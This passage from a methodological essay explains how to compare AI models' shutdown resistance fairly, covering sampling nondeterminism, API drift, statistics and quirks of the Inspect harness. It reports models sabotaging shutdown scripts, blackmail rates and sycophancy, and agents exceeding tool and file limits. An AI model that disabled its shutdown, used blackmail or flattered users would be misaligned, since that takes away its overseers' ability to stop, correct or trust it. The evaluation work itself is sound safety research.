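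The arithmetic varies because computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1234, rounds to 1230, adds 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1238 and rounds to 1240. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model's sums are very long, so the order still affects the result slightly.

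On a busy server, that order depends on other customers, because the server processes requests together in batches. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the size of the batch affects how the software splits each sum among the chip's cores. Software is "batch-invariant" if a request produces exactly the same numbers in a batch of any size, and most software is not. Users therefore see variation as the load on the server changes. The lab points out that repeating the same calculation on the same batch gives identical results, so the variation does not come from cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as a popular explanation holds.

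The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were the same. That software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate a batch of short replies.

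LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Testers can use this mode with open models on their own hardware, but not on the servers that run Claude or GPT models.

Perfect repeatability doesn't help much in estimating a rate. If a model gives the same answer 1,000 times because nothing varies, that is one observation. Runs can also repeat by accident. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 0.7 and at first got identical actions in more than 99% of runs. The service seemed not to apply the temperature fully until Mehta also set top-p, which removes unlikely tokens from the draw. A tester who missed this would have counted copies as independent runs.

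### Which tokens are sensitive to rounding

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities directly. They ran small open models on four kinds of chip, repeating each prompt 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The pattern was similar for every model and chip.

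It follows from the softmax formula. The rounding errors in the scores were about the same size for all tokens, but a change in score has most effect on the probability when several tokens are close competitors. For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens and rounding raises the score of one by 0.1:

- a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%
- a probability of 20% becomes 21.6%
- a probability of 99% becomes 99.1%

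At temperature 0, a tiny rounding difference can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the software picks. At higher temperatures, the software already picks tokens at random, so the difference only changes their odds. Fu and colleagues expect this to noticeably affect the text, and it probably does make individual runs harder to reproduce. But if rounding is as likely to raise the chance of sabotage as to lower it, it should have little effect on the average over many runs.

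Models still differ in how repeatable their answers are. Fu and colleagues attribute this to how often a model's top choices for the next token are nearly tied and to how long its replies are, since every extra token is another chance to diverge. This particularly affects models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, or the number or type of chips, could change models' answers, especially those of reasoning models.

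### Temperature 0 on commercial services

In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) asked commercial models to write the same software repeatedly at temperature 0, usually 50 times. The table shows how often the output was identical.

| Model | Identical outputs |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | about 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% to 64%, depending on the experiment |
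| Devstral (Mistral) | 52% |
| Mistral Medium | 0% |

Repeatability varies nearly as much among Anthropic's models as it does across the whole table, so it is not a fixed property of a model family. These figures come from one coding task, and a task with more close choices could rank the models differently. Many newer models probably don't accept a temperature setting, so the figures can't be updated to include them.

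Different text doesn't always mean different behaviour. In one experiment, ten runs of Claude Opus 4.6 produced six versions of a program, and every version passed all its tests. But when Mistral Medium wrote the program in Rust, all 50 versions were different and only 31 compiled.

### How one token redirects an agent

A changed token may only change the wording in an ordinary chat, but in an agent run it can change a command. That command's output then becomes part of the model's input for the next one.

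*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a software-repair task at temperature 0 that had the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, so it failed. The other searched a whole folder, found the right place and succeeded.

This was one of 60,000 runs, in which three open models attempted 500 tasks ten times each, with two harnesses and two temperature settings. For each combination of model, harness and temperature, the best of the ten overall scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points above the worst. Runs diverged later at temperature 0, but the spread of scores was no smaller. Temperature 0 also lowered one model's average score with one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%, so repeatability can be a poor reason to choose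 it.

Runs of the maths quiz can diverge in a similar way. If an early token leads the model to list the files in its folder, it may already have found the shutdown script when the warning arrives. In another run with the same model and settings, it might fetch the problems straight away and never find the script. A single run per model could therefore easily give the wrong impression. In Mehta's tests of four models on 200 research questions, ranking the models by one run per question gave a different order from ranking them by all ten runs 29.3% of the time.

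### Changes that more runs can't average out

Suppose a tester runs developer A's model in March and developer B's in May. A's model sabotages the shutdown in 15% of runs in March, but an April update lowers this to 10%, the same as B's rate in May. The comparison still shows a gap of five percentage points because it uses A's March result.

More runs make this mistake more convincing. If the observed rates match the true ones, 100 runs per model give a *p*-value of about 0.29, so the gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs per model, it is about 0.0007. The calculation is correct, and the two models did differ on the days of the tests, but it is a mistake to present this as a difference between the models as they are in May.

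Services change, sometimes without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked 189 API endpoints (each a particular model on a particular company's service) for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint a very short prompt and recorded the probabilities of the first token. They detected about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at the hosting company Fireworks, 1.3 at Microsoft's Azure and 0.8 at Chutes. The method can't distinguish a new model from new software or chips, and it only works where the API returns probabilities, so these rates may not apply to Claude or to OpenAI's newest models.

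Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's replies in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A shutdown test of that model during those weeks could have included runs from both working and faulty servers.

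Routing can cause similar problems. Large services spread requests over many machines, and an intermediary such as OpenRouter can choose between hosting companies. The route may affect which settings apply. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, found that OpenAI's API rejected requests that set a temperature for GPT-5 models. The same requests succeeded through OpenRouter, but the temperature had no effect. An ignored temperature setting may explain why Mehta's results for GPT-5 were nearly the same at three temperatures.

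| Source of variation | Do more runs average it out? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes | Repeat the test |
| Batch-dependent rounding | Mostly, if the runs cover different times of day | Spread out the runs |
| Routing among hosts | Only if the runs use the same mix of hosts as the service being studied | Fix the host, or record it |
| Update to the model or its software | No | Test the models over the same period |

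### Keeping the comparison fair over time

The simplest precaution is to alternate runs between the developers' models instead of finishing one model before starting the next. If the load or the harness changes halfway through, both models then have runs before and after the change. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning by AI agents, used a version of this by running any two methods it compared on the same day. A developer can still update one model during the test, but the tester can look for a jump in that model's results while the other model's stay level.

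*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent 200 requests to each model between 09:05 and 09:08 on one September morning. Such a short window leaves little time for an update, but a temporary fault could affect every run. Interleaving runs over several days is usually better for a shutdown test, provided the tester records the time of each run.

Testers should also request a dated version of a model where one exists. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, lists `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` as a dated version and `gpt-5.1` as a floating alias, a name that the developer can later point to a newer version. The model name in the API's reply doesn't always identify the version. In the lottery study, a request for `mistral-large-latest` returned that same name.

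Missing records can make old results hard to use. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) repeated 250 questions in February and September. The February records did not include the returned version names, and the requests came from a different location, so any change in the answers could not be attributed to time alone.

Even a dated model version can run on new chips or software. Some APIs have returned a fingerprint, a code for the configuration that produced a reply, and a change in the code shows that the configuration has changed. If an API doesn't return one, testers can make a rough substitute. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied at temperature 0, then send those prompts again later, because a small change in the model can change how likely each token is. They found such prompts easily on most of the endpoints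 they tried, but the method needs a very low temperature, so it probably won't work on models that don't allow that setting.

A more direct check is to repeat a control condition, such as the original shutdown prompt, at the start, middle and end of the study. This measures shutdown behaviour itself, but it can miss moderate changes unless each control has many runs. A fingerprint is much more sensitive, though it may differ after a software change that has no effect on shutdown behaviour. It makes sense to use both, and to run a larger control when the fingerprint changes.

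### What zero sabotage means

BlueDot found no sabotage by o4-mini in 100 replication runs with the clearer prompts and reported a standard error of 0.0. The usual formula, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is wrong here because it gives zero whenever the observed rate *p* is zero, even after only three runs.

A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making the result surprising. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no sabotage in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of

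*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. The limit is 3.0% for 100 runs, 0.6% for 500 and 0.3% for 1,000. These are one-sided limits. A two-sided 95% interval, which some software reports by default, ends at 3.6% for 100 runs.

Google DeepMind's 1,000 compliant episodes with Gemini therefore support a stronger claim than BlueDot's 100 runs, even though both results could be reported as "never". A 0.3% rate might still matter to a company that runs an agent 10,000 times a day, because it would mean about 30 incidents daily.

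Zero counts are also poor evidence that two models are equally safe. If one model has no sabotage in 100 runs and another has five sabotaged runs in 100, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a *p*-value of 0.06. The *p*-value falls below 0.05 only if the second model has six or more.

### Comparing 15% with 23.4%

BlueDot found that o4-mini sabotaged shutdown in 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 runs in the Palisade result it cites. BlueDot attributed the gap to its smaller sample. The two 95% intervals, 8% to 22% and 20.9% to 26.1%, overlap slightly, but two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap.

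A two-sample test first pools the results. There were 249 sabotaged runs in 1,100, or 22.6%. If both groups had that true rate, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.226 × 0.774 × (1/100 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.044

The observed difference is 0.084, or 1.91 standard errors. If nothing had changed between the two experiments, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.06).

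BlueDot's explanation is therefore plausible, but the result doesn't show that the rates are the same. A 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 15 percentage points. A comparison of this size would detect a true gap of 8.4 points only about half the time. BlueDot also ran its test later and doesn't say which dated version of o4-mini it used, so the served model may have changed.

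The effect of the clearer prompts is much easier to establish. BlueDot's two conditions gave 15 sabotaged runs in 100 and none in 100, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. A hundred runs per condition were enough to detect this effect, but not to tell whether the replication matched the original rate.

### Runs that share a task

All these calculations treat the runs as independent, which is reasonable for repeated runs of one prompt in one environment if the conclusion is only about that prompt and environment. Many studies use several tasks to draw conclusions about agents' behaviour in general. Runs on the same task then tend to have similar results, so each extra one adds less information than an independent run would.

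The software-repair experiment shows how strong this effect can be. Bjarnason and colleagues report how often an agent solved a task at least once in five attempts, and how often it succeeded all five times. The table compares two of their agents with a hypothetical agent that has the same chance of success on every task.

| | Single attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
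|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, observed | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| DeepSWE-preview, if all tasks were equally hard | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral 2, observed | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Devstral 2, if all tasks were equally hard | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

Both agents solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. A shutdown test could have the same pattern if, for example, one task has an obvious way to disable the shutdown and another doesn't.

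In an invented test, a model runs each of ten tasks 100 times. It resists in 40 runs on each of five tasks and never on the other five, so the overall rate is 20%. Treating all 1,000 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 17.5% to 22.5%. But a different choice of tasks could easily have included seven that produce resistance, or only three, which would have made the overall rate about 28% or 12%.

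To allow for this, the tester can resample whole tasks, a method known as a cluster bootstrap. The software draws ten tasks at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and keeps all 100 runs of each task it draws. It calculates the overall rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval, which in this example is about 8% to 32%. Adding tasks would narrow the interval, but running each task 1,000 times would hardly change it.

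When two models attempt the same tasks, the software should use the same draw of tasks for both and calculate the difference between their resistance rates for each draw. A task that provokes resistance in both models then shifts both rates together, so it adds less noise to the difference.

Resampling only the runs measures how much results vary on a fixed set of questions. Mehta's figure of 29.3% comes from choosing different runs for the same 200 questions, so it doesn't include the effect of choosing different questions. Similarly, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes through their 500-task benchmark, or 4,500 runs, per agent. That is enough for a claim about those tasks, but a new set of tasks could give a different result.

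## What does a common harness such as Inspect hold constant?

Inspect gives every model the same task, tool descriptions, sandbox, scoring code and log format. Whoever runs the model usually controls the chat template and the call parser, and Inspect can only pass on settings that the API accepts. It can't undo a model's training on a particular interface. It also has separate code for each developer's API, so a bug in that code can affect just one model family.

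### A shutdown task in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute develops Inspect with Meridian Labs. An evaluation combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, so a version of the maths quiz could look like this:

```python
@task
def quiz_with_shutdown():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("quizzes.json"),
        solver=react(tools=[bash()]),
        scorer=shutdown_outcome(),
        sandbox="docker",
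        message_limit=60,
    )
```

The dataset contains one sample per quiz, with the prompt and any files for Inspect to copy into the sandbox. The solver, which produces the model's response, is here `react`, Inspect's standard agent, with one tool that runs shell commands in a Docker container. The tester has to write `shutdown_outcome`, a function that examines the finished run and returns a score. To test another model, the tester changes the model name on the command line.

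On each turn, the agent passes the conversation, tools and settings to a model provider, the part of Inspect that communicates with one API. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model APIs* explains that the provider converts them to the API's native format. The provider may also merge consecutive user messages if the API requires it, so a shutdown notice sent as a separate user message could reach one model family as part of a longer message.

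Inspect then runs the model's tool call. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Tools*, Inspect reports expected errors, such as timeouts and missing permissions, to the model, which can try something else. Unexpected errors, such as a lost connection to the container, make the whole sample fail.

If a shutdown test really stops the container, Inspect may lose contact with it and record an error instead of a score. Runs in which the model allowed the shutdown would then drop out of the results, while runs in which it disabled the shutdown would stay in. The tester can avoid this by simulating the shutdown or writing a tool that catches the error.

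### One tool definition, several formats

In Inspect, a tool is a Python function with a description and a type for each argument. Suppose a tester replaces the shell command for fetching problems with a tool called `next_problem`, which takes an integer called `number`. Inspect builds one schema for the argument:

`{"type": "object", "properties": {"number": {"type": "integer"}}, "required": ["number"]}`

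The table abbreviates this schema to `{…}` and leaves out the tool's description.

| Destination | What Inspect sends |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | `{"name": "next_problem", "input_schema": {…}}` |
| OpenAI, Responses API | `{"type": "function", "name": "next_problem", "parameters": {…}}` |
| Google | `{"name": "next_problem", "parameters": {…}}` in a list of function declarations |
| Emulated tools | The schema inside an XML tag in the prompt, with a request to put calls in another XML tag |

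Inspect emulates tool calls by default for Llama models on Microsoft's Azure service, and testers can turn emulation on for several other services. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* warns that emulation works "with varying degrees of efficacy" and recommends native tool calls where they exist. The same Llama model could therefore use emulated calls on Azure and native calls on another service.

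Forced tool calls vary more. A tester might require every model to call a `decide` tool after the shutdown notice, so that no reply is ambiguous. Meta's API doesn't accept this setting, and DeepSeek's rejects it while the model is reasoning, so Inspect makes the call optional for those models. It does the same for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Under the same test code, Claude Haiku 5.5 must make the call and skips its reasoning on that turn, while Opus still reasons.

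Inspect also has an extra procedure for malformed tool calls from Gemini. For all models, it reports invalid arguments to the model as a parsing error. When Gemini's API reports a malformed function call, Inspect also sends a correction and tries again. *Model Providers* lists no similar procedure for Claude or OpenAI's models.

Some testers reach Gemini through a LiteLLM proxy, software that puts many APIs behind a single interface. The proxy hides Gemini's error code, so Inspect treats any turn with no text and no tool call as a malformed call. It retries up to three times, requiring a tool call even if one had been optional. But Google DeepMind found that Gemini sometimes made no call as a way of accepting the shutdown. Inspect would probably treat such a reply as an error and force Gemini to call a tool. If a Claude model returned an empty turn, the standard agent would only send a message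 asking it to continue.

Another option sends a request to a different Claude model if Claude's safety classifiers decline it. It is off unless the tester names a fallback model. If the classifiers declined the request containing the shutdown notice, the recorded decision would come from the fallback model instead of the model under test.

### One effort setting, several meanings

Inspect has a single setting for reasoning effort, with seven levels from "none" to "max", and translates the chosen level for each API. The table combines *Model Providers* with the UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning* to show what happens when a tester selects each of three levels.

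| Model | "none" | "medium" | "max" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | reasoning off | medium | max |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | error | medium | max |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | reasons at its default, medium | medium | max |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | no reasoning at the start, short notes between tool calls | medium | max |
| Gemini 4 Argon | reasoning off | medium | high |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | reasoning off | high | max |
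| Mistral Medium 3.5 | reasoning off | high | high |
| Kimi K3, on its developer's API | max | max | max |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | reasons at its default | medium | max |

A chart titled "all models at medium effort" could therefore include one model at its maximum effort and two at high effort. For older models without effort levels, Inspect converts the setting to a token budget. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both appeared in the 2025 shutdown tests, get 10,000 tokens at "medium" and 16,000 at "high". Inspect passes the effort level itself to OpenAI's o3.

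Inspect often can't send a temperature setting. Anthropic's API rejects it as of the version dated 21 October 2026, so Inspect drops it for every Claude model and logs a warning. Inspect also drops it for GPT-5.5 and later OpenAI models unless reasoning is off, and for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in all cases. If a tester sets temperature to 0.7 for every model, the setting therefore applies only where Inspect still sends it.

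*Reasoning* has a table of the defaults that should apply when a tester leaves reasoning effort unset. The table lists "medium" for GPT-5.1, but Microsoft's documentation lists "none". A tester who relied on the wrong one would misreport whether the model had been reasoning.

Inspect logs every model's reasoning in the same kind of block, but the contents vary. An open model may return its full reasoning. Recent Claude models often return a summary, and OpenAI's API returns an encrypted record, with a summary on request.

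### Why the version number matters

Inspect had 24 releases between 16 September and 31 October 2026, about one every two days. Many of the fixes in its changelog concern a single provider. The last column of the table is an inference about how each fault could have affected a shutdown test. The changelog doesn't list any published test as affected.

| Fixed in | Models | Earlier fault | Possible effect |
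|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3.267, 22 September | Grok | Inspect silently dropped calls to its code-execution tool when xAI's API labelled them as calls to a built-in tool | Attempts to interfere, or to comply, never run |
| 0.3.269, 25 September | Grok | Some safety refusals made the sample fail | Refusals disappear from the rates |
| 0.3.278, 9 October | Claude 4.6 and later | Inspect did not apply a ban on parallel calls if the tester had also set effort | Claude fetches several problems at once and triggers the shutdown before reading the warning |
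| 0.3.281, 15 October | Gemini, through LiteLLM | A hint about function calling made the model repeat its calls | Gemini fetches again without having decided to |
| 0.3.283, 21 October | Models from Mistral and on the hosting service Groq | Inspect did not send tool errors to the model properly | The model doesn't learn that a command failed |

The Claude fault would have affected even a careful tester who had banned parallel calls so that no model could miss the warning. The Gemini hint was meant as an improvement. Version 0.3.275 had added it to the system prompt two weeks earlier, so during those two weeks a test that appeared to give every model the same system prompt could have given Gemini a longer one.

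A tester can prevent such changes during a study by pinning the version, which means using one exact release, such as 0.3.287, for every run. The developers' client packages need pinning too. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Python package sends the API version that rejects temperature, so upgrading that package alone could change the requests to Claude.

Pinning a version preserves old bugs along with old behaviour, and it doesn't control which model the developers run on their servers. Since 10 September 2026, DeepSeek has answered requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` with the newer V4.1 Flash, so the same test code and model name would have tested different models before and after that date. If a serious bug forces an upgrade halfway through, the safest course is to rerun every family on the new version, including those the bug did not affect.

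### Running a developer's own coding tool

Inspect runs Claude Code, Codex CLI and similar products through an agent bridge. The product runs inside the sandbox and sends its requests to a local address, and the bridge passes them to the model under test. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* is a package of such products, which a tester can use in place of `react` in the code above without changing the dataset, sandbox or scorer.

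Inspect's defaults, however, differ from the product's own. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge*, Inspect ignores the product's temperature and reasoning effort because they may have been chosen for another model. It also removes the request headers that switch on Anthropic's beta features. Claude Code makes some background calls to a smaller model, and the bridge redirects these to the model under test. The products usually run with their permission prompts turned off. A tester can restore the product's settings with one option, and can also map the smaller model's name to the right model.

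Adding a tool can create a difference between model families. Suppose a tester gives each product an extra tool called `accept_shutdown`, which runs outside the sandbox. By default, the bridge runs such a tool only when it can match the request to a call that the model made. Claude Code offers the tool to the model directly, so the request matches. With most current GPT models, Codex CLI has the model write a script that calls the tool. The bridge detects only the call to run the script, so it denies the request. These models would then be unable to accept the shutdown even if they tried, unless the tester had turned off the matching rule.

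The records are also less reliable. Inspect logs what the model receives and writes, but the product runs its own shell and reports the results, which Inspect doesn't check. The UK AI Security Institute recommends a native agent such as `react` when a tester needs a reliable record of tool calls. Such a record matters in a shutdown test because a model that interferes with the shutdown mechanism may also interfere with other software in the sandbox.

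### Is a shared harness a neutral one?

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it argued that secure sandboxes are hard to build and that it makes little sense for every group to build its own. Apollo had also found it painful to convert its evaluations for partners who used other frameworks, and hoped that Inspect would become the standard. It was impressed by how quickly Inspect's developers answered questions and added features.

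Apollo weighed these advantages against losing control over design decisions, waiting longer for features it needed, and spending weeks converting old evaluations and finding new bugs. The reasons on both sides are sensible, but none is about fairness between model families. They show that a shared framework saves work and is easier to check, which is useful for shutdown tests, given how hard it was to reconcile the four versions of the maths quiz.

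Standardisation also has a drawback that a single organisation would hardly notice. When groups use different harnesses, a fault in one tends to make their results disagree. If they all use Inspect, the same fault can recur in every replication and look like confirmation. A second implementation of an important result is therefore worth having, even if it is crude.

Few direct comparisons exist between Inspect and another harness. The closest for shutdown is BlueDot's replication of Palisade's test, but it also differed from the original in date and number of runs. The Inspect version of Anthropic's blackmail test gave a rate close to the original's for Claude Opus 4, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it gave 30%, compared with 65% in the original. If Sonnet's true rate were 65%, ten runs would give 30% or less only about 2.6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.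 Something other than the framework may have changed, though.

There is more evidence about agents' success at ordinary tasks. METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared its standard agents with the developers' own products. METR's simplest agent works much like `react`. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 outperformed METR's agents. This weakens the objection that a generic harness must handicap models trained for their developers' products, at least for those two models.

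Models can still behave differently in harnesses that give them similar success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran two models in several coding harnesses and found that each model's pass rate varied by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses. But the number of tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40, and each harness had its own typical failures, whichever model it ran. OpenCode's were idle loops and timeouts. Some scoring rules count an idle turn after a shutdown notice as non-compliance, so a harness that produces many idle turns could change the shutdown result without changing how many tasks the model solves.

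Inspect is a good default for a cross-developer shutdown test, mostly because other people can read and rerun the code. But readers can infer less than they might expect from knowing that all models ran in Inspect.

### What a shutdown test should publish

Inspect already collects much of what a reader needs. Its log has a record of each model call, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.event*, with the input, tools, settings, output, retries and errors, and it can include the raw request and reply. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log* documents a command that exports the configuration of a run. A cross-developer comparison should come with:

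- the exact versions of Inspect, the developers' client packages, the sandbox image and any coding product
- the model name in each request, the name or version in the reply, the hosting company and the dates of the runs
- the full prompts and tool definitions, and the role of the message that carries the shutdown notice
- whether each model's tool calls were native, emulated or text-parsed, and whether any were compulsory
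- the temperature, reasoning effort and output limit that the tester chose, next to what each API actually received
- the rules for retries, messages asking the model to continue, and fallback models, with counts for each model
- the scoring code, and the number of compliant, non-compliant, undetermined and failed runs for each model
- the complete logs, with raw requests and replies where the developers' terms allow it

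## Which ablations would separate the harness from the model?

An ablation reruns an experiment with one component changed to measure its effect. The most useful ablation for comparing developers would run every model family through the same shutdown task twice, once in a common text format and once with native function calling. If one family resists more in both formats, the tool-call format probably didn't cause the difference. If the ranking reverses, testing in only one format would have given a misleading comparison. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for shutdown, but researchers have run similar ones on other safety-related behaviour.

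### The basic design

Two families and two formats give four combinations, or cells. Statisticians call this a crossed design because every family runs in every format. All four cells use the same sandbox, maths problems, shutdown notice and scoring code, which is fairly easy to arrange in Inspect. The tester also has to hold fixed several things that tend to change along with the format:

- the number of commands per reply, by banning parallel calls in the native version and using a stop sequence in the text version
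- the prompt, which should differ only in the lines that explain how to issue a command
- the rules for retries and for messages asking the model to continue
- reasoning effort and temperature, which should stay the same for each family in both formats
- the dates, by alternating runs among the four cells

Some differences will remain, such as whether the shutdown notice arrives in a tool result or a user message. The four cells therefore measure the effect of the whole format, and identifying which part of it matters requires smaller ablations.

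The tester then varies reasoning effort within each model family, and temperature for the models that accept it. Comparing a family with itself avoids having to assume that one developer's "medium" equals another's. Ideally, the tester runs each effort level in both formats, because a text format that requires written reasoning could supply some of the reasoning that a low effort setting removes.

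Missing combinations of model and harness make their effects harder to separate. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 166 runs of coding agents, in which 93 models had run in only one scaffold (another word for harness) and 39 scaffolds had run only one model. It attributed 38% of the variation in ability to scaffolds, but for most runs the split between model and scaffold depended largely on an assumption in the statistical model. Among models run in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran at least two models, the scaffolds' share was 14%.

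Safety tests have the same problem. *HarnessRisk* (2026) ran four models from Chinese developers in three harnesses, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in only one, so its results can't show how changing the harness affects those two. Biyani and colleagues used three interfaces for shutdown requests, but each interface had its own tasks.

### Three effects from four cells

The table shows invented rates of non-compliance for two families.

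| | Text format | Native calls | Change from text to native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 15% | 20% | +5 points |
| Family B | 18% | 13% | −5 points |
| A minus B | −3 points | +7 points | |

The harness effect is the change in the rate when the format changes and the family stays the same. It is +5 points for A and −5 for B, which average to zero. The family difference is the gap between A and B in the same format. It is −3 points in text and +7 with native calls, which average to +2.

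The interaction is the difference between the two harness effects:

(*p*(A, native) − *p*(A, text)) − (*p*(B, native) − *p*(B, text)) = 5 − (−5) = 10 points

Subtracting the two family differences gives the same answer, 7 − (−3) = 10. A is less resistant than B in text and clearly more resistant with native calls. Someone who saw only the averages would miss this and conclude that the format makes no difference and that A is slightly more resistant.

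The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. If native calls raise one family's rate from 1% to 2% and another's from 10% to 20%, the interaction is 9 percentage points on an absolute scale but zero on a relative scale, because both rates doubled. The tester should choose a scale before seeing the data.

### A small average effect and a 35.6-point split

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran a crossed experiment with six models from six developers. Each model answered the same questions in four ways:

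- Direct API: the model answers in a single call.
- ReAct: the model can reason in a loop and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The third combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user's stated opinions.

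After exclusions, 60,112 scored evaluations remained. None covered Gemini on sycophancy, because the service had answered those requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. The rate was almost the same with ReAct (75.1%) and multi-agent (75.0%), but it fell to 68.6% with map-reduce. Scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. But the effect of map-reduce on sycophancy results varied greatly between models.

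| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Non-sycophantic answers, map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The changes for Claude and Llama differ by 35.6 points but almost cancel out in the average, as the harness effects do in the invented example. That difference comes from one scaffold and one benchmark, while the 0.5% describes the whole grid.

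Expressing an effect as a share of variance also makes it look small when outcomes are yes-or-no. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so most of the variation is between individual answers. The four overall rates average about 73.7%, so the variance of a single answer is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The variance among the four rates is only about 0.0009, roughly 0.4% of that, which is close to the figure from Gringras's fuller analysis. Yet those four rates include a drop of 7.3 points for map-reduce, or one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

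The benchmark's large share mostly reflects how much harder some benchmarks are than others. A shutdown test with a single task would have no such variation, so the large share is not evidence that harnesses are unimportant when comparing developers.

Gringras also compared response formats, giving five models 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did best in the multiple-choice version, with 57% non-sycophantic answers to Claude's 42%. In the open-ended version, Claude led by 75% to 60%. The scoring method also changed, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the open-ended ones. The reversal could therefore come from the format, the scoring or both.

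A shutdown experiment could repeat this mistake if it scored native tool calls with a file check and text tool calls with a model's judgement. It would be better to convert both kinds of log into the same action format and score them with one rule.

The experiment did not test shutdown, scheming or power-seeking, and most of its tasks only required answering a question. It also used one text-based parser for all models, so it did not compare common and native formats. Its results show how a harness can affect model families differently, but we can't use them to predict which family would resist shutdown more in a given harness.

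### Interactions in agents that act

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the proposed design. It gave agents workplace tasks with limits on the tools and files they could use and the information they could share. Some models ran both in a shared harness, OpenClaw, and in their developer's own product. The table gives the average score for staying within the limits, where 1 is perfect.

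| | OpenClaw | Developer's product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.34 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 (Claude Code) |

Here the ranking does reverse. GPT-5.4's score falls by 0.19 in its own product and Claude's rises by 0.09, so the interaction is 0.28. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's lower score to its taking many more actions in Codex. But the comparison replaced the entire harness and moved each family to a different product, so it can't show whether the tool-call format contributed.

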